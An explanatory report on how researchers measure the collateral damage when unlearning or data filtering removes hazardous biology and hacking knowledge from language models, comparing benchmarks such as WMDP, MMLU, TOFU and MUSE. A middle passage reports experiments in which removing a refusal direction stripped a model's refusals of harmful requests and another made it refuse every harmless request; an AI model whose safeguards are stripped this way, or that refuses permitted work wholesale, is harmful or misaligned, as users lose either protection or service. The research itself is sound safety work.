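# Measuring the capability lost when dangerous knowledge is removed from AI models

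## What it means to remove knowledge from a model, and what can be damaged

A large language model learns to predict text, and in the process picks up knowledge of nearly every subject people write about, including how pathogens spread and how attackers break into computers. Some of that knowledge could help someone do great harm. Developers can keep this dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, which is called data filtering. They can also use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses the knowledge without being retrained from scratch. With either method, the model may also lose knowledge or skills that its developers meant to keep. This loss is called collateral damage.

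In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested an unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The model's score on a multiple-choice test that stands in for knowledge useful to bioweapons makers fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and its score on the college biology questions changed little. But the model became much worse at MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless. Virology of this kind is adjacent knowledge, which is close in subject to what the developers wanted to remove but not itself dangerous.

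After removal, a model may have lost most of its pathogen knowledge and also answer some ordinary biology questions worse. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic and someone who teaches nurses about viruses could accept the same measurements of both effects and still disagree about whether the removal was worth it.

### Where the knowledge sits

A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Each layer in turn transforms the activations, and the last one produces a probability for each possible next token. A fact, such as that smallpox is a virus, is spread over many weights, and a text about tax law passes through the same layers as a text about smallpox. From earlier attempts at unlearning, Rathi and Radford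 (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the way models are organised does not suit the precise removal of knowledge after training.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a toy classifier that shows how removing one piece of knowledge can damage others. The input is a list of numbers $x$. For each possible answer the classifier has a row of weights $\theta$, and the answer's score is the product $\theta \cdot x$. To stop the classifier giving a certain answer to $x$, a training step subtracts a small multiple of $x$ from that answer's row. Because the same row scores every other input, the answer's score for another input $x'$ also shifts, in proportion to the overlap $x \cdot x'$. The score doesn't change if there is no overlap, and it changes nearly as much as it did for $x$ if $x'$ shares most of its features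 with $x$. Real networks are more complicated, and how much two subjects overlap inside one has to be measured by experiment, but the toy classifier gives a reason to look for damage close to the target first.

### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

The basic measure of a model's knowledge is its prediction loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model has to predict two words in a sentence about vaccines, and gives the right words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The losses are 0.22 and 1.61, or 0.92 on average. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, here 2.5, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among two and a half words. If an unlearning run halves both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5.

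Accuracy can miss this change because it counts only how often the right answer ranks first. If 0.4 is still the highest probability for the first word, and the model already had the second word wrong, it gets one out of two both before and after. Loss registers the change but is hard to translate into anything a user would notice. Rathi and Radford relied on loss for their smaller models because, even with nothing removed, those models did too poorly on exam questions for accuracy to reveal a difference.

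Multiple-choice scores should also be compared with the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. With four options, a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest will score about $k + (1-k)/4$. On that assumption, Zephyr-7B's 63.7% corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers, and its 31.2% to knowing about 8%. The raw score roughly halved, but the share of answers known fell by more than four fifths. Correcting for guessing can therefore substantially change the measured removal strength, meaning how much of the targeted knowledge or skill a model loses on a stated test.

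### Routes to removal

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep.

Gradient ascent is the most direct method. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. Because the loss has no upper limit, each further step can change the weights about as much as the one before, even after the model has stopped predicting the forget text. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent alone to make a model forget biographies of invented authors, its general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

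Negative preference optimisation (NPO), their remedy, replaces the loss with one that levels off:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. Differentiating the loss shows that each example's gradient is the one it would have under gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, that factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have little further effect on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, under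 the assumptions of their theory, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In tests on the invented authors, NPO gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the data, whereas earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method behind the Zephyr-7B result, acts on the activations inside the model instead of on its predictions. Li and colleagues pick a random direction $u$ once and keep it fixed. They then train the model to minimise

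$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations at one chosen layer before and after the change. The first term drags the activations on forget text towards a large multiple of the random direction, which later layers cannot make sense of. The second holds the activations on retain text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. Only three layers change.

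Concept removal targets an idea, such as gender or sentiment, rather than a body of text. It relies on the hypothesis that a high-level concept corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, find such a direction by training a simple classifier to distinguish the activations on two sets of prompts, such as truthful and untruthful ones. If the hypothesis holds, subtracting the component of the activations along that direction removes the concept. For image generators, the goal may instead be to stop the system from producing a certain output, such as a particular artist's style.

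With data filtering, the model never learns the dangerous material, so nothing has to be removed from it after training. In its research on the method, Anthropic used a classifier to score every training document for harmfulness, dropped those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model loses useful knowledge when the classifier wrongly flags harmless documents and when discarded documents also contain harmless passages. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, and found that filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents preserved more biology for the same loss of medicine.

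### What developers are known to use

Leading developers say they remove dangerous knowledge by filtering training data. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, its 2025 models with publicly downloadable weights, focusing particularly on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company also roughly halved several biology datasets.

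In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). It still scored higher than Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien (2026), a researcher who has trained filtered models, called the results weak and judged that developers of open-weight models are only now beginning to invest in filtering.

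Companies that keep their weights private appear to rely on other defences. Anthropic (2026) lists "deduplication and classification" among the filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and relies on automated filters to block such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates that model's hacking ability as critical and describes stronger protections around it. Both models still have a good deal of dangerous capability.

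A comparable public record is hard to find for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, which look like research methods for now. But the lack of a record is only weak evidence that companies don't use them, because companies disclose so little about training. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune (2025), even about filtering at OpenAI and Anthropic, "who knows if they do it".

### Facts, skills and behaviour

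Zephyr-7B lost facts about virology, and the choice of retain set helps explain why. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but they switched to general Wikipedia text because RMU worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set. When the two were similar, the model relearned what it was supposed to lose. With Wikipedia text, the training did nothing specific to preserve introductory virology. Performance also fell sharply in computer security, the subject closest to the hacking knowledge they also removed.

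Unlearning can damage a model's skills while leaving many facts intact. For comparison, the same researchers ran older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and scored each result on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU and 7.33 on MT-Bench. After a method named SCRUB, it scored 51.2% and 1.43, so it could still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly but could barely hold a conversation. Another method, SSD, lowered the MMLU score further, to 40.7%, but left the MT-Bench score at 5.48. Which of the two methods appears less damaging therefore depends on the test a developer uses.

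The third kind of side effect is changed behaviour. The model may keep its knowledge and abilities but tell the truth less often, or refuse requests it used to accept. Dang and colleagues studied this by changing the target in an RMU-style method. They pushed the activations on forget text in a direction that represented a concept, such as refusal, rather than in a random direction, and again held the activations on Wikipedia text in place.

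Their most striking experiment measured refusals in Llama-3-8B. The original model refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions. It refused 4.8% after unlearning with a random direction, and all of them after unlearning with the refusal direction. Yet the two unlearned models scored similarly on the usual tests, MMLU (62.7% and 62.5%) and the hazardous questions (34.0% and 31.8%). The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, which is crude but very unlikely to explain a jump from 5% to 100%. Removing the refusal direction from the activations, a procedure meant to make the model safer, cut its refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%.

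Some abilities improved after unlearning. With a direction for truthfulness, Zephyr-7B rose from 39.0% to 44.9% on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, while its hazardous knowledge dropped to near chance. With a direction for "name the capital of this country", its accuracy at naming capitals when given only the country's name rose from 24.6% to 69.0%. The original model already reached 91.5% when the prompt asked for the capital, so the gain came from the model behaving as though it had been asked, not from new knowledge of geography. Gains could also come with losses in other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.1% to 47.2% on school mathematics problems posed without worked examples, but its MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 58.7%.

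Dang and colleagues chose these directions deliberately, so their results are better evidence of what RMU-style unlearning can do to behaviour than of what it usually does. With a random direction, as in RMU itself, truthfulness and refusal of harmless requests barely changed. But Mistral-7B's accuracy on a set of positive film reviews fell from 89.8% to 6.1% after unlearning with a random direction. In 93.2% of cases it gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative". Zephyr-7B got slightly better at the task after the same treatment. The drop is one result on one model, but evaluators looking for lost biology knowledge probably would not have tested film reviews.

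Anyone judging a removal therefore has to decide whether a missing fact about viruses, a broken conversation and a new habit of refusing all count as damage, and whether to subtract an unplanned improvement from the total. They also have to decide how much damage a given removal strength can justify.

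## The view that broad benchmark scores are enough

Most researchers who publish an unlearning method judge its effects by two scores. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge should fall to the level of guessing, and accuracy on a broad test of everything else should stay the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) defines the ideal as about 25% on the hazardous questions and about the original model's score on the broad ones. On this view, a model that meets both conditions has lost the hazardous knowledge and little else.

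### The tests

The hazardous-knowledge test is usually WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000. A public test can't contain the most dangerous facts, so the questions cover knowledge that leads to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. The model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, both before and after unlearning.

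The broad test is usually MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. MMLU doesn't require the model to write anything. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. MT-Bench partly makes up for this by testing the model in multi-turn conversations, with GPT-4 scoring its replies out of ten.

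Li and colleagues' 2024 results for RMU set the pattern for later papers. All figures below are percentages except those for MT-Bench.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP, computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 7.65 | 7.59 |
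| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Most of the visible damage is in the virology and computer security rows, so someone who reads only the first four rows sees a success for both models.

### Why researchers rely on them

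There is a good case for stopping at the first four rows. The tests consist of a few thousand multiple-choice questions, so they need little computing power and no expert graders. They are also public. Li and colleagues report that before WMDP, evaluations of hazardous capabilities were mostly private and covered a few specific routes to harm, so outside researchers had no common measure of progress.

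Public tests also let readers compare results across papers. Li and colleagues measured 58.1% on MMLU for the original Zephyr-7B. Two years later, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, measured 58.5% for the same model.

Broad scores also reveal the worst failures. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a method called GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered Zephyr-7B's combined WMDP score to 27.0% but also lowered its MMLU score to 44.4%. A newer method, BS-T, reached 26.6% on WMDP and kept 52.6% on MMLU. A reader can see that the second result is better without knowing any virology. *SAUL* (2026) makes the comparison cleaner by tuning every method to a WMDP score near 25% before comparing MMLU scores. One method, designed to resist relearning, scored 41.4% on MMLU, while the others scored about 54%.

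An average is also a reasonable measure of harm to users as a whole. Suppose one in every hundred questions people ask is about virology, and the removal makes the model get an extra quarter of those wrong. Users then receive one extra wrong answer in every 400. A developer could reasonably accept that loss to make a pathogen harder to build. This argument assumes that the test's mix of subjects resembles what people ask about, but MMLU has the mix of an exam.

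The pairing was still standard in late 2026. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) says that most unlearning papers report a WMDP score beside a whole-MMLU score. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) interprets lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting and higher MMLU accuracy as better preservation.

### What an average can hide

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score in one MMLU subject by 25 points and leaves the other 56 alone. If every subject counts equally, the average falls by

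$$\frac{25}{57} \approx 0.44 \text{ points.}$$

A model that scores 50% on a subject in a four-choice test would drop 25 points if it lost all its knowledge of that subject and had to guess. Its average across a broad benchmark might barely change, so a developer who tolerates a one-point fall in that average could miss the loss of two subjects.

Many evaluators, including Pan and Wang (2026) in *ICCU*, instead pool all the questions, so larger subjects count for more. Virology has 166 questions, so Zephyr-7B's fall from 52.4% to 25.9% means 44 fewer right answers, or 0.31 points on a test of 14,000 questions. The 20 answers lost in computer security add another 0.14. A one-point fall across MMLU is about 140 answers, so if the questions are pooled, more than half of the net loss came from the other 55 subjects, which lost between one and two answers each on average. Correcting for guessing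 makes the contrast sharper. The share of virology answers the model knew fell from about 37% to 1%, while the share across all of MMLU fell from 44% to 43%.

The same dilution affects refusal rates. Pan and Wang's method leaves a model's weights unchanged and makes it refuse questions on forbidden topics. With this method, Qwen3-14B refused 3.3% of MMLU questions, a rate Pan and Wang describe as minimal. But 3.3% of MMLU is about 460 questions, and virology and computer security have only 266 between them. The reported rate would be the same whether the refusals were spread evenly or included every question in both subjects.

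The choice of retain set can also inflate the average. *TULIP* (2026) points out that retaining a model's behaviour on general text may favour general tests such as MMLU. With RMU, retaining behaviour on Wikipedia text protected the kind of knowledge that most of MMLU covers.

### TOFU, MUSE and single-number scores

Two other common benchmarks deal with privacy and copyright rather than weapons, and they measure damage closer to the forget set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then has it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. It then tests what the model still knows about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

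On each of these sets they compute three scores. One is the probability the model gives to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Another is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. The last comes from the truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average adjusted probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{adjusted probability of a paraphrased right answer}}$$

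The score is $1 - R$, or zero if $R$ is above 1. Three scores on three sets make nine, and TOFU's "model utility" is their harmonic mean:

$$U = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

A low score pulls a harmonic mean down more than it does an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth drops to 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but $U$ is 0.45. This protects against some of the dilution that affects MMLU. But each of the nine scores is itself an ordinary average over many questions, so a small group of ruined answers can still leave a score almost unchanged.

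The formula also varies between papers. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean to average the probabilities of the wrong answers, while Maini and colleagues' original formula uses an arithmetic mean. If two wrong answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 and the right answer has 0.5, the original formula gives a score of 0.5 and the newer one gives 0.6. TOFU model utility can therefore mean slightly different things in different papers.

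Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test the removal of news articles and of the Harry Potter books. They set six criteria, including the absence of memorised text and of privacy leaks. The one that directly measures collateral damage is utility preservation, the average ROUGE score of the model's answers $f(q)$ to questions about the retain set:

$$\text{Utility preservation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(q,a)} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big)$$

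Here $N$ is the number of questions and $a$ is the reference answer. For Harry Potter, the retain set is a fan-written encyclopedia about the books, so these questions are much closer to the forgotten material than most of MMLU is. They are a poor test of whether the model can still do arithmetic. Like MMLU, the measure detects severe failures. *GROM* (2026) reports that gradient ascent reduced it to zero on the news articles.

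Many papers of 2026 go further and merge forgetting and damage into a single number. To choose between candidate models quickly, Yang and colleagues use a deviation score, for which lower is better:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1 - K)^2}$$

$F$ is the model's score on the forget set and $K$ its score on the retain set, both between 0 and 1. A model that loses no useful knowledge but still scores 0.3 on the forget set gets a 30, as does a model that forgets all the forbidden material but drops to 0.7 on the retain set. The formula weighs leftover forbidden knowledge against lost useful knowledge in the same way whether the forbidden material is a novel or instructions for growing a pathogen.

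For their final results on TOFU, Yang and colleagues take the root mean square of an erasing score and a retention score, which rewards uneven performance. If both are marked out of ten, a model that gets 10 for erasing and 0 for retention scores 7.07, while a model that gets 7 for each scores 7. Llama-3.2-3B's combined score rose from 5.57 before unlearning to 5.64 after GradDiff. But the mark a language model gave its answers to forget-set questions, for qualities such as fluency and relevance, fell from 6.25 to 0.05. Readers can see this problem only because Yang and colleagues published both scores.

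*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* averages all six MUSE criteria, so utility preservation gets a sixth of the weight. In its results, one method scores higher overall than another (0.670 against 0.659) but preserves slightly less utility (0.693 against 0.701). *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, warns that such aggregates depend on how researchers scale and combine the component scores, and recommends reading them alongside those scores.

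### Noise, faulty questions and shared facts

Publishing subject scores creates another difficulty because small tests are noisy. For a model that scores about 58% on MMLU, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.8 points either way. For virology alone it is nearly 8 points. The margin on a change is somewhat smaller when the model answers the same questions before and after, but subject scores, which can reveal local damage that the average hides, are still less precise than the average. A fall of 26.5 points in virology is far too large to be noise. The fall in college biology, from 68.1% to 63.2%, is a difference of seven questions out of 144 and could be chance. Training adds further variation. *SAUL* reports 54.2% ± 0.3 on MMLU, against 54.0% ± 0.4 for its closest rival, and rightly calls the two comparable.

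MMLU is also an unreliable measure of virology, which *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) lists among the five subjects with the most faulty questions. The largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions but first on the questions without errors. Faulty questions probably also explain why GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on virology in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with 93.9% on college biology. If so, Zephyr-7B's original 52.4% was closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

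Multiple-choice tests miss other losses. A model can pick the right letter but be unable to explain the answer, as Zephyr-7B's poor conversation after SCRUB suggests. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that a model treated with RMU could not coherently answer a harmless question about how virology relates to other sciences. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) keeps accuracy as its main measure of forgetting, but to catch smaller losses it also records the margin in favour of the correct answer, which can shrink a lot before the model changes its choice.

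Facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set are harder to deal with. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a system called LUCID that breaks a text into simple facts, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School". They ran it on MUSE's forget and retain sets and found that 31.7% of the news facts and 33.7% of the book facts in the forget sets had exact matches in the retain sets. A model that has unlearned correctly should still know these facts, but MUSE counts that knowledge as a failure to forget.

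When Jiang and colleagues dropped the questions about shared facts, the ROUGE scores of four unlearned news models fell from 0.24–0.28 to 0.20–0.22. The original scores had overstated the remaining forbidden knowledge by 20% to 26%. A method can therefore improve its forgetting score through collateral damage, by destroying facts it should have kept.

LUCID also showed that MUSE's 100 forget-set questions covered only 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. Only 473 of the 2,922 book facts they covered were ones the model should have forgotten. These figures are rough, because a manual check found that LUCID had extracted only 76% of news facts and 61% of book facts correctly. Jiang and colleagues audited only MUSE's coverage of knowledge to be forgotten, and leave its coverage of knowledge worth keeping to future work.

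WMDP has a similar overlap by design. Its biology section includes 228 questions about research on viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genetic material into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this research has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but judged that wide public access to the information would bring little value and could do harm. A model that falls to 25% on WMDP has therefore lost some medically useful knowledge, and someone who disagrees with their judgement would count part of the removal as damage. For chemistry, Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefits of unlearning outweighed the loss of general ability, so they left that knowledge in place.

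### Publishing more of the results

Defenders of broad tests can accept most of these criticisms and still use the tests. Li and colleagues did not rely on the average alone. Their paper also reports the virology and computer security results, and presents them as a sign that RMU unlearns too much. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes MMLU as a "sanity check", and it works well as one because a sharp fall in the score is good evidence against a method, though a steady score is only weak evidence in its favour.

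The easiest improvement is to report the subjects separately, since an evaluator who has run MMLU already has those scores. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* divides the questions into those adjacent to the target and general ones, and scores each group separately. Grouping related subjects also reduces noise, because a group of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points, less than half that of virology alone.

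Open-ended tests can measure abilities that multiple-choice tests miss, depending on how the answers are scored. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) supplements MMLU with tests of truthfulness, question answering and free writing. It scores the writing by the variety of its two- and three-word sequences, which would detect repetition but could miss varied nonsense. *CRISP* (2025) gives the model harmless openings such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking" and has Claude Sonnet 4 rate each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for staying on the subject. This takes more work than marking multiple-choice answers, and the ratings can be wrong, but it tests whether the model can still write about medicine.

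Even separate subject scores may not test deep enough knowledge, because MMLU's virology questions are introductory. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that high scores on standard tests can give a false sense of success, and adds 100 harmless questions per domain that match the technical depth of WMDP. Once virology is reported separately, someone also has to decide how far its score may fall, a choice developers could avoid when they reported only the average. Neither WMDP nor MMLU specifies a limit.

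## The view that damage must be measured by closeness and worst case

Other researchers argue that unlearning damages some knowledge far more than the rest, so the distribution of the damage matters more than its average. They measure how damage changes with distance from the forget set and look for the worst failures. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, compared 15 ways of making Llama-3-8B forget well-known people such as Stephen King. The original model scored 63.3% on MMLU, and every unlearned version scored within 0.6 points of that. On questions about closely related facts, the original scored 87.6 and the unlearned versions scored between 61.4 and 81.4. Part of that range comes from differences in removal strength, since the version that kept the most had also forgotten the least. Even so, these losses of 6 to 26 points near the target did not show up in the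 MMLU scores.

### Damage at increasing distances

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the effect of distance across 100 forget sets. They converted Wikipedia passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and grouped passages with similar embeddings into ten topics. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned each set separately, in two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the targeted words.

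They then divided each model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before, for the forget set, for other passages on the same topic, and for passages on the other nine topics. A ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled. In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set, lower on the same topic and lowest on other topics. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity there by between 5% and 65%. Removing some topics caused wider damage than removing others, and some topics were damaged more than others when a different topic was removed.

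Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages to check whether gradient ascent had made Llama lose facts as well as fluency.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

To compare damage across forget sets, they define a collateral damage ratio:

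$$\rho = \frac{\ln\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\ln\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

Here $\text{PPL}_f$ is the perplexity on the forget set and $\text{PPL}_e$ is the perplexity on the passages the evaluator chooses to check. The logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction loss, so $\rho$ is the rise in loss on those passages divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. It is 0 if the loss on those passages did not change, 1 if it rose as much as the loss on the forget set, and above 1 if it rose more.

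The table's perplexity ratios give

$$\rho_{\text{same topic}} \approx \frac{\ln 3.49}{\ln 4.97} = \frac{1.25}{1.60} \approx 0.78, \qquad \rho_{\text{other topics}} \approx \frac{\ln 2.31}{\ln 4.97} = \frac{0.84}{1.60} \approx 0.52.$$

These ratios are approximate because they are calculated from averages over many runs. Elsewhere, Su and colleagues give slightly different averages for the same setting (5.20, 3.80 and 2.42), which would make the ratios 0.81 and 0.54. Either way, the damage to unrelated subjects was about half the damage to the target, which is a poor result for a removal meant to be targeted.

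The damage looks smaller when measured by accuracy. Dividing the drops in the same way gives 3.6/9.3, or 0.39, for the same topic and 2.9/9.3, or 0.31, for other topics. The same-topic ratio is half what it was when the same models were measured by loss. A likely reason is that loss also counts the ordinary words that hold sentences together, so gradient ascent may have made the model worse at predicting text in general without destroying as many facts. Loss might matter more to someone who needs the model to write about a subject, and accuracy to someone who needs correct answers. The removal also looks less successful when measured by accuracy. Perplexity on the forget set rose fivefold, yet the model still answered more than half of the forget-set questions correctly.

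These results come from gradient ascent with no retain term, so nothing in the training preserved other knowledge. They are weak evidence of how much damage a more careful method would do. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the damage. If a method raises perplexity by 5% on the forget set and by 2.5% elsewhere, $\rho$ is 0.51, almost the same as for the heavily damaged Llama, even though the method barely changed the model. Reports of a collateral damage ratio should therefore include the removal strength.

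Defenders of the average can also cite the accuracy drops. If a user asked 1,000 questions, divided equally among the ten topics, the model would lose about 4 correct answers on the forget set's topic and about 26 on the other nine. Damage per question is greatest close to the target, but most of the lost answers can still be far from it because much more knowledge lies there.

Su and colleagues removed harmless encyclopedia topics. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern after the removal of hazardous biology. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions from those articles. They then tested Llama-3-8B after each of eight unlearning methods. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target. Accuracy recovered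 smoothly with distance under ELM but stayed low even on remote subjects under GradDiff. When they repeated the test on other models with ELM and RMU, each method produced almost the same curve as it had on Llama-3-8B. If this holds more widely, a developer could learn a good deal about a method's side effects from tests on someone else's model.

### Predicting the damage

Running an unlearning method 100 times to find the safest forget set takes a lot of computation, so Su and colleagues tried to predict $\rho$ in advance. They trained three kinds of statistical model on 80 features of the two sets of passages, such as their length, their vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. All the features were measured before unlearning. In one test, they left out each of nine topics in turn and predicted its results from the other eight. In another, they predicted the results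 for a tenth topic that they had set aside throughout.

The best of the three predictors in each case accounted for 53% to 87% of the variation in $\rho$ on the left-out topics, and for 58% to 89% on the tenth. NPO was the hardest method to predict and UNDIAL generally the easiest. These ranges somewhat overstate how well a developer could predict $\rho$, because a developer would have to pick a predictor before seeing the results. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the predictor that did best on the nine topics accounted for 87% of the variation there but only 50% on the tenth.

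The distance between the average embeddings was the most informative single feature, and sets that lay farther apart damaged each other less. On Llama, Su and colleagues compared predictors that used only the relation between the two averages with predictors that used all 80 features, scoring both by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. Using all the features raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but made almost no difference for UNDIAL, which went from 0.60 to 0.59. Elsewhere they report a rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent, which is hard to reconcile with 0.54. If the lower figure is right, the predictions could help a developer decide which subjects to test first, as Su and colleagues recommend, but they couldn't replace the tests.

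### Close in what sense

Two texts can be close in subject, in wording or in the activations they produce inside a model. Xu and colleagues (October 2026) measured closeness by activations. They averaged the activations on the forget set and measured how far each retain example lay from that average, giving more weight to differences in directions where the forget examples varied little. They then compared the model's answers before and after unlearning and found that answers to retain examples nearer the forget set had changed more. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers.

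Xu and colleagues also applied the finding by showing nearby retain examples to the model more often during unlearning. This raised the score on related facts from 61.6 to 67.7 in one training set-up and from 65.3 to 71.1 in the other, while the forgetting score moved by half a point or less. The distances hardly changed during training, so a developer could calculate them once at the start.

The SUITE protocol separates several kinds of closeness. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built it around four subjects to be forgotten: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each, an AI model generated 16 tiers of related subjects, ordered by closeness, and the researchers checked them by hand. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier covers the shuttle itself, including the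 year of its first flight, and later tiers cover other shuttles, other accidents and more distant subjects. Separate questions have the same form as a forbidden question but a different subject ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"). Others reuse a word in an unrelated sense, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. A last group covers general knowledge.

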